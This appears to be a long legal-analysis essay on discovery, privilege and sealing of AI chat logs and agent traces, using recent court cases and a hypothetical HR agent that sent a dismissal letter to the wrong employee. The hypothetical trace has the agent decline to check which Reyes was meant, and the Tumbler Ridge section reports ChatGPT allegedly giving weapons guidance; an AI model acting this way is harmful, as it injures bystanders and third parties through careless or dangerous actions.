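Magistrate Judge Wang allowed The New York Times to withhold its employees' AI chats seven weeks before she first ordered OpenAI to hand over its users' chats. Times employees use OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer, and OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft had asked for every prompt and answer in the tool's logs. The Times replied that lawyers would first have to check each entry for legal advice and for material covered by the reporter's privilege, which protects journalists' confidential sources.

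Wang denied the request on September 19, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, mainly because she found the logs irrelevant (Wang, 2025). She considered the cost of a privilege review only as an alternative ground.

### The million-dollar review

Wang reasoned that fair use depends on what OpenAI did with the Times's articles, while the defendants were asking what journalists did with OpenAI's models. The Times cannot infringe its own copyright or compete with itself, so its employees' chats could not show how anyone else used ChatGPT. If the defendants wanted to prove that journalists find the models useful, it was enough to show that journalists used them, and the Times said it had already produced its policies and training materials. In a separate copyright case, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*, a New York magistrate judge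 ordered a group of publishers to give the AI company Cohere their newsroom policies on AI. Policies reveal few secrets and take little effort to review, but they don't show an overseer what anyone did.

Wang then assumed that the logs were relevant and worked out the cost of checking them. At a minute each, 80,000 entries would take about 1,333 hours. Two lawyers each working 60 hours a week would need about 11 weeks, and at $750 an hour they would cost about $1 million. The defendants had called the burden minimal because the logs would fit in a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes, but file size has little to do with how long the logs take to read.

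Her arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a lawyer at that rate must read every entry. The table compares this with reviewing a random sample and with a review in which software screens the entries first. The software example uses invented rates: 2% of the entries are privileged, and a classifier finds 95% of those by flagging a tenth of the log. Lawyers then read the flagged entries, plus 2,400 unflagged entries as a check.

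| Method | Entries lawyers read | Hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 80,000 | 1,333 | $1,000,000 | A lawyer has checked every entry |
| Random sample | 2,400 | 40 | $30,000 | The share of any kind of use, to within two percentage points |
| Software first | 10,400 | 173 | $130,000 | Nearly 80 privileged entries slip through |

A sample would have been enough for the defendants to show how journalists use the models, and Wang noted that their demand for every log counted against them. A request for a sample would still have failed on relevance, but not on cost. The software-first review saves most of the money but misses some secrets, which are then disclosed. An order under Rule 502(d) would prevent that disclosure from waiving attorney-client privilege, but the opponent's lawyers might already have read the entries, and the rule does not protect a reporter's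 source. Software that searches for lawyers' names is also unlikely to recognize a source whom a reporter mentions by first name.

An agent's run takes longer to read than a single prompt. If the HR agent handles 50 tasks each working day, it produces about 12,500 runs a year. At ten minutes a run, having a lawyer review them all would cost about $1.56 million for one manager's inbox. Ana Reyes needs only the run that sent her the letter, which a lawyer could check for $125 at the same rate.

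The Times had lost about five months of ChatExplorer logs because an employee thought the system kept them for a year, when it deleted them after 90 days. Wang held that this loss could not support sanctions because the logs were irrelevant. That follows established law, but an operator that loses an agent's traces will want the same ruling, and its opponent will struggle to prove that the traces were relevant when nobody can read them.

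### Heppner's reports for his lawyers

In *United States v. Heppner*, the privilege itself was in dispute. Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. He included information from his lawyers and later gave them the reports, but they had not asked him to use Claude. In November 2025, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 of these documents.

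Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in New York ruled on February 10, 2026, that the government could read Heppner's chats with Claude. He gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and in his view the documents failed at least two parts of that test. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' text and disclose it to others, including regulators. Rakoff supported the second point with Judge Stein's January decision, which let newspapers read 20 million logs of strangers' ChatGPT conversations under a protective order.

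The purpose of the chats was harder to decide, because Heppner's lawyers insisted that he had written the reports to talk to them. Rakoff answered that the test was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. He added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have worked like a professional who acts as a lawyer's agent and is covered by the privilege.

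Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. He held that it did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. Rakoff openly disagreed with a magistrate judge of his own court, who had protected material that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the decision surprising.

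Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* disputes the finding on confidentiality. Courts routinely accept privilege claims over email that passes through outside companies' servers, and many of those companies reserve the right to disclose text, as Claude's terms do. If reserving that right destroys confidentiality, much of lawyers' email should lose its protection too.

The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff by arguing that a chatbot, unlike an email server, answers the messages it receives. Rakoff had already addressed a similar comparison, from commentators who liken Claude to a word processor in the cloud. He replied that using a word processor is not privileged in itself, and that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

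That is a good answer to the claim that Heppner was in effect consulting a lawyer. It does not answer Steptoe's objection, because whether a company keeps text confidential does not depend on whether its software replies. Confidentiality also mattered to the result. Notes that a client writes to show a lawyer can be privileged, and Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from such notes because Heppner had first shared their equivalent with Claude. If Claude is more like an email server, the documents look much more like those notes. Rakoff was probably right that a conversation with Claude is not privileged in itself, but it is less clear that he was right to reject the comparison with notes.

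### Warner's drafts and later rulings

On the day Rakoff ruled, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected another litigant's chats. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, without a lawyer, and had used ChatGPT to help with drafting. Gilbarco demanded everything concerning her use of AI, or else a privilege log. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she objected that the company "cannot discover what I think; that's my thought process".

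In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) refused both requests. Gilbarco had filed its motion after discovery closed, and the material was irrelevant or at best marginal. It was also work product, because Rule 26(b)(3) protects what a party, not only the party's lawyer, prepares for litigation. A litigant waives that protection by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to let an adversary obtain it. Warner did neither by typing it into ChatGPT, since AI programs "are tools, not persons". The same order required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, which work-product protection did not cover.

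The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Rakoff's discussion of waiver concerned attorney-client privilege, on which Patti did not rule. Disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy that privilege, while work-product protection survives most disclosures. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* concludes that the judges applied the same principles to different facts.

That goes slightly too far. Rakoff required a lawyer's involvement for work-product protection, but the text of the civil rule does not. He was hearing a criminal case, where the civil rule did not apply, and the criminal rule that Heppner cited did not help him because the FBI had seized the documents under a warrant. Neither decision covers a civil litigant who has a lawyer but consults Claude without telling the lawyer. The rule's wording favors that litigant, but a judge who adopted Rakoff's reasoning might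 rule against them.

Later courts have mostly sided with Patti on work product. Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas* reports that in *Morgan v. V2X*, decided on March 30, 2026, a federal court in Colorado also held that only disclosure to an adversary, or disclosure that substantially raises the chance of it, waives the protection. The Texas Business Court took the same view in *Tate*, protecting a litigant's AI chats and rejecting the defendants' reliance on *Heppner*. The Texas Lawbook cautions, however, that the Texas court did not address attorney-client privilege. A litigant's preparation with a chatbot is therefore fairly safe from disclosure in several courts, but using a chatbot still does not count as consulting a lawyer.

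All these cases concern people who typed into chatbots, so they apply to an agent only by analogy. Nobody was preparing for litigation when the HR agent sent the letter to Ana, so work product protection is largely irrelevant to the original trace. The lawyer's email was privileged when it arrived, but the firm may have lost the privilege by letting an agent read it. In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner put privileged information into Claude, he waived the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". The HR agent sends the email's text to a model supplier whenever it opens the message. If a court combined Rakoff's footnote with the Kansas ruling that folder access counts as submission, it might find that the firm waived the privilege the day it connected the mailbox.

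That result would be harsh, and probably wrong where a business contract requires the supplier to keep the text confidential and not to train on it. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026), in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, expect courts to distinguish closed systems from the public chatbots in both cases. Del Pizzo and Singh (2026), in *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research*, also think the result could change if a tool neither trains on its users' text nor reserves the right to use it. An overseer who doubts a privilege claim over agent records should therefore ask for the supplier's contract.

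### The prompts behind an expert's reading list

The Connecticut ruling on an expert's prompts concerned another kind of protection, an agreement between the parties. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". Her research assistant ran Shell's documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private Microsoft Azure server, and she read the ones it picked out.

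On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the prompts. Dechert describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind in federal court. The parties had agreed not to seek each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications" from the drafting of reports, and CLF argued that prompts were notes. Farrish found the wording too unclear to block relevant discovery, according to JetStream Security. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF also objected that the order required it to produce prompts that did not exist, and in early June Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order while he reviewed it.

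Oliver affirmed the order in full on November 20, ending the suspension, and gave CLF until December 18 to comply, according to Minerva26. CLF had told Shell in August 2025 that it had stored no experimental prompts, so it may have little to hand over, but Farrish left sanctions available if CLF's answer turns out to be untrue.

The parties' August 2024 agreement did not mention AI. An operator and an overseer who want to keep reasoning traces out of a dispute should name the traces in their agreement, because a court may not read "notes" to include text that a model wrote. Using a private server did not keep the prompts out of discovery either. Showing that text stayed confidential might help, but confidentiality alone does not exempt it from disclosure.

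### A privilege log for the Reyes run

Heppner's lawyers listed his documents on a privilege log as "artificial intelligence-generated analysis", with the explanation "conveying facts to counsel for [the] purpose of obtaining legal advice". Best Law Firms' *In a First, Court Finds Using AI Tools Ends Attorney-Client Privilege* describes the entry as a red flag for the prosecution. The log worked as intended in that respect, because the government could see what to challenge before it read the documents.

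But the entry omitted the facts that decided the case. No lawyer had directed the work, and the tool was public, with terms that allowed disclosure. Those facts came out through the lawyers' concessions and the privacy policy. A log for an agent should include such facts from the start. The log for the run that sent Tom Reyes's letter to Ana might look like this, with attorney-client privilege as the basis for every entry.

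| No. | Record | Description | What the firm produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email, March 4 | From outside lawyer to HR manager; legal advice on a personnel matter | Nothing |
| 2 | Tool log, March 12, step 3 | Automatic copy of no. 1; contract bars the model supplier from disclosing it or training on it | The step, with the email's text masked |
| 3 | Reasoning trace, March 12, step 4 | Two sentences in which the model paraphrased no. 1; no lawyer directed the run | The trace, with both sentences masked |
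| 4 | Stored memory, March 12 | One line that the agent derived from no. 1; loaded in 50 later runs | The date of the entry and a list of the runs |

With these entries, Ana's lawyers could challenge the supplier's contract or ask why a line of legal advice was loaded in 50 other tasks, but they could not tell whether the firm had masked the right words.

Suppose the two hidden sentences read: "The lawyer wants the letter out by Friday. I will not stop to ask which Reyes." The first repeats legal advice, and the second explains the mistake. Privilege protects communications between lawyer and client but not the underlying facts, so the firm should produce the second sentence. If it masks both, however, the third entry will still look proper. The problem is worse when a model puts the advice and its own guess into one sentence, as models often do, because someone must then decide where one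 ends and the other begins.

### One email, a thousand entries

Agents also copy privileged text into many records. A language model does not retain the earlier steps of a task, so the software usually resends the history at each step. If the logging system saves every request in full, an email containing legal advice that the agent opens early will reappear in each later record of that run. The agent may also store a summary of the email in memory, and the advice then enters a new set of logs whenever the software loads that summary for another task.

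Suppose the Reyes run continues for 20 steps after the agent opens the lawyer's email, and the resulting line of memory is loaded in 50 later runs of 20 steps each. The logging system will then hold 1,020 copies of the email or the line. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each entry, an item-by-item log will take 85 hours and cost $63,750 at Wang's rate, even though all the entries concern one email.

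A category log would cost far less. Software can find exact copies by matching text, so the firm could cover all 1,020 in two entries, one for the email and one for the memory line, each giving the number of copies and the run numbers. Paraphrases should keep their own entries, because each involves a judgment about what the model took from the lawyer.

The amendments of December 1, 2025 require the parties to discuss privilege claims early, which helps mainly with timing. Under Rule 16, the judge may also put the method of describing withheld material in the scheduling order, but the amendments prescribe no format. The rule-makers had already accepted in 1993 that descriptions by category may be enough when a party withholds very many documents. Early discussion is especially useful for agent records because a firm that knows what the privilege log must contain can tag its lawyers' messages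 before it exports anything. The discussion also gives an opponent the chance to object to a bad category.

The privileged category should cover only text that repeats or paraphrases what the lawyer wrote, not "everything after the agent read legal advice". An action the agent takes after reading advice is not itself advice. The broader definition would let the firm withhold most of the Reyes run, including the instruction to send the letter, because the email was still in the model's input when the agent acted.

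Someone still has to check the privilege claims. Warner had asked for the unprivileged parts of materials from Gilbarco's HR investigations and an itemized log of those materials. Patti instead read the two disputed reports privately and upheld the company's claims. A judge can't do that for a thousand log entries, but a court could appoint a special master, an outside lawyer who would read every paraphrase and a random sample of the exact copies. If the master sampled 60 copies and found that the firm had properly withheld all of them, the master could be 95% confident that the firm had improperly withheld fewer than about 5% of the exact copies.

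In a private audit, where no court can appoint a reviewer, the firm's lawyers could hire one as their agent. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which Rakoff cited, an appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant working for a law firm in that role. Hiring the reviewer this way would strengthen the claim to privilege, but the reviewer would be working for one side.

### Records routed through lawyers

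Rakoff's remark about what might have happened if counsel had directed Heppner gives companies a reason to involve lawyers in their use of AI. Mukhi and colleagues advise companies to have counsel direct any AI use connected with legal advice, and to document it. This is sensible for real legal work, but a firm with something to hide could misuse it by having its general counsel "direct" the HR agent, sending every trace to the legal department and marking the whole archive privileged.

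Existing law already covers the simplest tactic, which is to send the records to a lawyer. Rakoff said that sharing unprivileged communications with a lawyer does not "alchemically" make them privileged. Before upholding the claims over Gilbarco's reports, Patti checked that the investigators had prepared them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. An agent that sends dismissal letters is doing ordinary business, even if a lawyer receives a copy of its trace. An overseer can usefully ask whether the record would exist if no lawyer had requested it.

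Work done after the mistake is harder to classify. Once Ana complains, the firm's lawyers may rerun the task or ask the agent to explain itself. A court might well protect these new traces because they would be created on a lawyer's instructions and in expectation of a lawsuit. That protection is reasonable while the original trace survives, but if the firm lets the original expire after 30 days and keeps only the rerun, the privilege would cover everything that is left.

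Warner had a way around her opponent's privilege that Ana would lack. Gilbarco had named the people its lawyers interviewed, and Patti pointed out that Warner could have questioned them herself. Ana can question the HR manager, but the agent chose the address. If someone asks the agent about that choice months later, it may produce a different explanation, or the supplier may have replaced the model, so the original trace is the closest thing to a witness's account from the time.

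A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, so it should have to keep the trace once Ana has complained. An auditor who arrives before any complaint cannot rely on that duty, but the audit contract could require the operator to save each trace to ordinary business storage as the agent writes it, before any lawyer has a reason to ask for it.

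## When a disclosed record becomes public

If a privilege claim fails, the record goes to the overseer, who may then want to quote it in a court filing or a published report. American law has separate rules for whether an overseer may see a record and whether anyone else may see it afterwards. Operators often treat the two as one question, opposing disclosure to a single opponent by describing what would happen if everybody read the material.

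The US Supreme Court separated disclosure from publication in 1984, in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart*. The leader of a small religious group was suing the Seattle Times for libel, and the paper demanded information about the group's donors and members in discovery. The trial judge ordered the group to supply much of it but forbade the paper to publish it or use it outside the case. The Supreme Court upheld that ban, partly because evidence that the parties exchange before trial is not traditionally public. The paper could still print anything it learned elsewhere. The donors were in much the same position as Joan Pike, since their names were in somebody else's files and they were not parties to the lawsuit.

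A ban of this kind works while the material stays in the lawyers' files. Once a lawyer attaches a document to a motion, it normally joins the court record, which anyone may read unless the judge seals it. A recent California dispute over a mass shooter's ChatGPT conversations shows how hard it can be to persuade a judge to seal a document.

### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and she opened another. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge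 shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits by victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have warned the police, and that two employees who reviewed the account had recommended it. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for a report.

Some disputes about the chats concern access. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

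By then, the dispute in the California lawsuits was over whether the public could see the chats. The plaintiffs knew them well enough to propose redactions, but OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to keep thousands of messages from the public. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 and set the release for December 8. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in access.

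Corley called a "blanket" sealing request "particularly inappropriate" because press coverage had already made many of the conversations known. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them that autumn, one of which relied on unnamed sources. Her reasoning is sound for the chats that Mother Jones described, since sealing those would protect very little. It is weaker for the chats that nobody had leaked, and it gives anyone who wants a record unsealed a reason to leak part of it first. But OpenAI had asked to seal everything, without separating the chats that were still secret from those already reported.

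OpenAI also relied on other people's interests, citing the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. She added that no "entity or individual" in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for more than a month.

That is a fair answer to a company that would itself be embarrassed by the chats, but it would be a poor rule for an agent's records, because the outsiders in them will usually be silent only because they don't know about the filing. Someone who feared that Van Rootselaar had written about them could have learned of the motion from the news. Pike has no reason to suspect that a tool log contains her medical note, and nobody will report on a motion in Ana Reyes's lawsuit. Before a court treats outsiders' silence as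 indifference, whoever files the record should have to mask their details or notify them.

### The Stored Communications Act

OpenAI's most ambitious argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law. With certain exceptions, the Act bars companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public from revealing their contents. Courts have generally read it to stop civil litigants from subpoenaing an email provider for the text of someone's messages, so litigants have to ask the account holder instead. If the Act covered ChatGPT, OpenAI could have used it to oppose both giving the chats to the plaintiffs and publishing them.

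Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, adds that this holding included the second account. Corley ruled on what OpenAI proved, so another company with a better argument could still try to show that the Act applies.

The statute's wording suggests how hard that would be. The Act mainly covers services that carry messages between people, but a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own software. If OpenAI counts as the recipient of those messages, the Act lets it consent to their disclosure. The Act also covers services that store or process a customer's data, but only if the provider may not access the contents for any other purpose, and OpenAI's consumer terms have allowed it to train on conversations. Steptoe's comparison between a chatbot and an email server, which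 was persuasive about confidentiality in *Heppner*, helps less here because the Act's definitions are narrower than the ordinary idea of confidentiality.

OpenAI has also argued differently in another case. In August 2026 it asked a court to dismiss a user's privacy suit because she had accepted terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The two positions can be consistent, since a user may agree to some disclosures and not others. But consent is one of the Act's exceptions, so an overseer facing a secrecy argument should check what the operator has told other judges about its terms.

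For agents, the Act may matter most when a litigant seeks copies. The Act binds only services offered to the public, so it does not stop Reyes's employer from producing its own mail, but it does bind an outside company that hosts the firm's mailbox. A litigant who cannot subpoena Pike's note from the email host might therefore try the company that supplies the agent, whose logs may contain the same text. It is unsettled whether the Act protects that copy, though Corley's ruling lends some support to the litigant's position.

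### What stays sealed

The plaintiffs had requested the redactions that Corley allowed. According to Faisal, these cover conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, along with some identifying information. The parties still have to work out what to withhold. The Canadian Press reports that they have 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for the weapons chats, while Faisal says they have seven days to discuss redactions and 14 to file motions defending each one.

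The plaintiffs also wanted to hide "potential minor sexual content", and Corley refused. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems and allegedly asked for violent sexual fantasies. Readers could not judge that issue without reading the exchanges.

The weapons advice stays sealed even though it is presumably important to the lawsuits too, perhaps because a description of it is enough. The public can learn that ChatGPT explained how to make an explosive without seeing the instructions, which would endanger other people. The same reasoning would protect Pike, since a reader told that a colleague's note about shift cover mentioned Ana can understand the misdirected letter without the diagnosis. But the sentence in the reasoning trace where the model guesses which Reyes to write to would have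 to be public, however much it embarrassed the firm.

### Why sealing is harder than getting a protective order

A protective order requires only "good cause". The parties often agree on one at the start of a case, covering whatever either side marks confidential, and the judge signs it without looking at any documents. That is tolerable because the public has little stake in papers that no judge has relied on. But once a judge uses a document to decide who wins, the public can't tell whether the decision was right without reading it.

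The federal appeals court for California and other western states set out the tougher test in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). The party that wants secrecy must give compelling reasons, supported by specific facts, that outweigh the history of public access and the policies favoring disclosure. A judge who seals the record must state the factual basis and may not rely on conjecture. Trade secrets can qualify, as can material that somebody would use out of spite or to spread a libel. A litigant's embarrassment or fear of further lawsuits is not enough.

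The test for sealing a document depends on the filing it is attached to. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), the same appeals court required compelling reasons to seal whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits". Good cause is usually enough for a discovery dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), in a copyright case against Anthropic, covered sealing requests from both the fair use dispute and discovery disputes. Its account of the legal standard began with the public's right to know.

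An operator that relied on a protective order when it handed over its records may therefore be surprised. Under the local rules of Corley's court, marking a record confidential does not by itself justify sealing it. Courts in New York word their test differently, but OpenAI has had trouble there too. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang refused to seal parts of filings that the company said contained "highly sensitive technological markers", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). Those filings concerned only the preservation of evidence. Wang later cited the protective order as a safeguard for the users behind the 20 million ChatGPT logs. The order does protect them, but if the publishers attach a user's chat to a motion for judgment, someone will have to persuade a judge to seal it to keep it out of the public record.

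A judge would probably keep Pike's note sealed if anyone asked. Judges regularly seal the medical details of people who have nothing to do with a case, and hers would not help anyone evaluate the ruling.

### How often chats become public

The Washington Post reviewed public court cases in August 2026 and found 12 from the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). This count does not show how many conversations the public can now read, and it is probably too low because much of the evidence that investigators and litigants collect never becomes public. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, more than four times the number in the same period of 2024. The two numbers measure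 different things, but both suggest that officials and lawyers see many chats that the public never does.

In one of the cases, a teenager whom court records call R.K.C. sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. His father had told him that he would get a million-dollar settlement and wondered what would make him happy if that didn't, and R.K.C. had asked the chatbot to explain the remark. The remark is now in the news. The initials hide the family from strangers, but not from people who know them. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, said the ChatGPT messages did not affect the outcome. If he is right, the father's private remark became public without helping to decide the case.

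The father's words reached ChatGPT because his son chose to repeat them, a filter that is missing when an agent opens a mailbox.

### Copies that travel further

A record can also reach new readers by mistake. In February 2026 an Ontario judge heard a request from Jackson, a plaintiff in a proposed class action against OpenAI in British Columbia. Jackson wanted to use an unredacted affidavit and exhibit that somebody had inadvertently put in a public court file in a different case, as Kimmel (2026) recounts in *Endorsement (Applicability of Ontario Court's Sealing Order)*. The dispute was over whether the Ontario court's sealing order prevented this use. A court cannot make people forget what they have read, however it rules. In the US, the Rule 26 procedure for retrieving documents sent by mistake would not help Pike, because Pike's note is not privileged.

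Audits create more copies of a record. If an auditor keeps a copy of the Reyes run, Ana's lawyers can subpoena the auditor as well as the firm, and a confidentiality clause between the two may not stop them. A federal agency that holds the run may receive a request for it under the Freedom of Information Act. That law has exemptions for personal privacy and confidential business information, but an official has to notice Pike's note before applying one. An auditor who reads records on the operator's machines and takes away only notes would leave fewer copies for others to demand, but the notes would be harder to check.

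### Cockpit voice recordings

American aviation law has more developed rules on who may see a record after an accident. Airliners carry a recorder that captures what the pilots say. After a crash, investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, listen to all the relevant audio, usually with a small group that includes representatives of the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The group prepares a transcript.

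Under section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the US Code, the NTSB may not release any part of the recording to the public. But it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of its other factual reports.

In lawsuits, Section 1154 normally bars litigants from obtaining the recording through discovery. A judge may allow this only after listening to the recording privately and finding both that the available transcript does not give the litigant enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is needed to provide it. The judge must then issue a protective order that limits use of the recording to the case and access to people who need it for the case. If a party uses the recording as evidence, the judge must keep it under seal. In Corley's court, by contrast, the party seeking secrecy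 had to justify it.

There are good reasons to treat the recording differently from the transcript. Pilots agreed to be recorded every day at work for the sake of safety, and they would have cause to resent it if broadcasters could play their last words. Federal Aviation Administration rules likewise bar the agency from using the recordings to penalize airline pilots. Hearing a dying person's voice also distresses relatives in a way that reading a transcript mostly does not, and the transcript contains nearly everything the public needs to understand the crash. Investigators can still listen to the recording for stress in a voice or a change in the sound of an engine.

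### Would the cockpit rule work for agents?

The rule would suit a single incident quite well. A judge could read the Reyes run privately in ten minutes and decide whether a masked extract was enough for Ana's lawyers. In one respect, the case for protecting outsiders is stronger than the case for protecting pilots. Pilots know about the microphone and have a union to negotiate over it, while an outsider like Pike has neither advantage.

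Having a judge review the whole record would work badly for an archive. Cockpit recorders have typically kept the last two hours of sound, and even the 25-hour recorders that Congress called for in 2024 hold only what one person can listen to in a few days. At ten minutes each, the HR agent's 12,500 runs a year would take a judge about 2,083 hours, a full working year. For an audit of the whole archive, somebody would have to draw a sample first.

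An agent's records are also already text. Transcribing a cockpit recording removes the voices, which are the most painful part, but a copy of a tool log would still contain Pike's diagnosis. The nearest equivalent to a cockpit transcript is an extract of the relevant steps that replaces names with consistent labels such as "Person A" and omits irrelevant private details.

Whoever prepares that extract should have no stake in what it shows. The NTSB meets this condition because it did not operate the aircraft and does not have to pay damages. If the AI agent's operator chose the relevant steps, the overseer would have the same problem the publishers had when OpenAI offered to search its own logs. Outside evaluators like those some AI companies now admit after an incident could prepare the extract, provided that they see the complete run and the operator cannot veto their choice of steps.

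The cockpit rule is only a partial precedent for keeping an operator's traces secret, because the same statute requires the NTSB to publish the relevant parts of the transcript. Applied to Tumbler Ridge, the rule would probably have made public many of the violent conversations that Corley ordered released. It would mainly have affected the rest, which would have stayed closed unless a litigant showed a need for it.

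A version of the cockpit rule might divide the records from the Reyes run. Privilege needs separate treatment because letting an auditor read the lawyer's email could waive it.

| Record | Auditor | Ana's lawyers | Public, if the case reaches judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, search and address chosen | Everything | Everything | Everything, with Tom as "Person A" |
| Trace of the choice between the two employees | Everything except legal advice | Everything except legal advice | The same, with outsiders' names and private details masked |
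| Pike's note | Full text, read on the firm's machine | The sentence about shift cover | "A colleague's message about shift cover" |
| Lawyer's email | Date, sender and general subject | Date, sender and general subject | Date, sender and general subject |
| Other runs that year | A random sample | More runs only if a judge finds this one insufficient | Error rates |

The firm and its auditor could set the terms in their column by contract, and the firm and Ana's lawyers could agree on theirs in a protective order, but neither agreement would settle the last column. Congress told judges to seal cockpit recordings, but no comparable statute covers agents, so a judge would have to apply the ordinary sealing test regardless of what the parties had agreed. Pike's best protection is therefore to have the firm remove her diagnosis from the copy it gives Ana's lawyers, so that they cannot file it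 in court.

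## Meta v Commission: private data in a regulator's document request

Some regulators do not let a company withhold documents it considers irrelevant. In 2020 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, ordered Meta (then Facebook) to hand over every document that matched a list of search terms, except privileged ones. Meta objected that the terms would catch private information about its employees and people they knew. The lawsuit that followed concerns emails and other internal documents, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. It is still probably the closest European courts have come to judging an auditor's broad demand.

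### How the search terms worked

In March 2019 the Commission asked Meta more than 100 questions about its business. Meta chose its own search terms to find documents, and its outside lawyers decided which results were relevant. The Commission later argued that requests by topic had yielded little, according to Macfarlanes' *Commission accused of using information requests as fishing expedition*. In November 2019 it issued a decision telling Meta to run the Commission's own search terms on the files of particular employees ("custodians"). After Meta protested, the Commission replaced that decision in May 2020 with two new ones, one about Meta's use of data and the other about Facebook Marketplace, its classified-ads service. Slides by Alessi (2026) show that the number of custodians fell from 58 to three. Meta faced a penalty of up to €8 million a day if it didn't comply.

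The Commission took many of its search terms from Meta's internal emails, some of which a UK parliamentary committee had published. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the EU General Court traced four of these terms to their sources. The table lists the four terms, with an invented example of what else each would catch.

| Search term | Where the Commission found it | An innocent match |
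|---|---|---|
| "big question" | An email about denying some companies access to Facebook's data | "The big question is whether Dad can live alone" |
| "for free" | An email on whether outside developers should pay for data | "She's offered to babysit for free" |
| "shut* down" | Documents on cutting off rivals, including the video app Vine | "They're shutting down his school" |
| "not good for us" | A 2012 email about developers who took data and gave none back | "This marriage is not good for us" |

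The asterisk stands for any ending, so "shut* down" also finds "shutting down". Other terms required a combination of words, such as "compet* + shar*" or "line + block*". "Line" is presumably the messaging app, but the search would also return a message about a blocked phone line. The choice of custodians made irrelevant results more likely. Meta described them as public figures who oversaw every part of the company and ran their own philanthropic projects, so their files covered far more than data policy.

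An unnamed source told Reuters that there were about 2,500 search phrases (Gadgets 360, 2020). Under the decision on data alone, the terms matched 729,417 documents. Meta agreed to provide 645,459 of these and contested the other 83,958, or about 12%. By Meta's account, the contested documents included wills, letters to doctors, papers about the guardianship of children and employees' political opinions. They also included tax and content moderation files, which are plainly business documents even if they are irrelevant to the inquiry.

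### The data room

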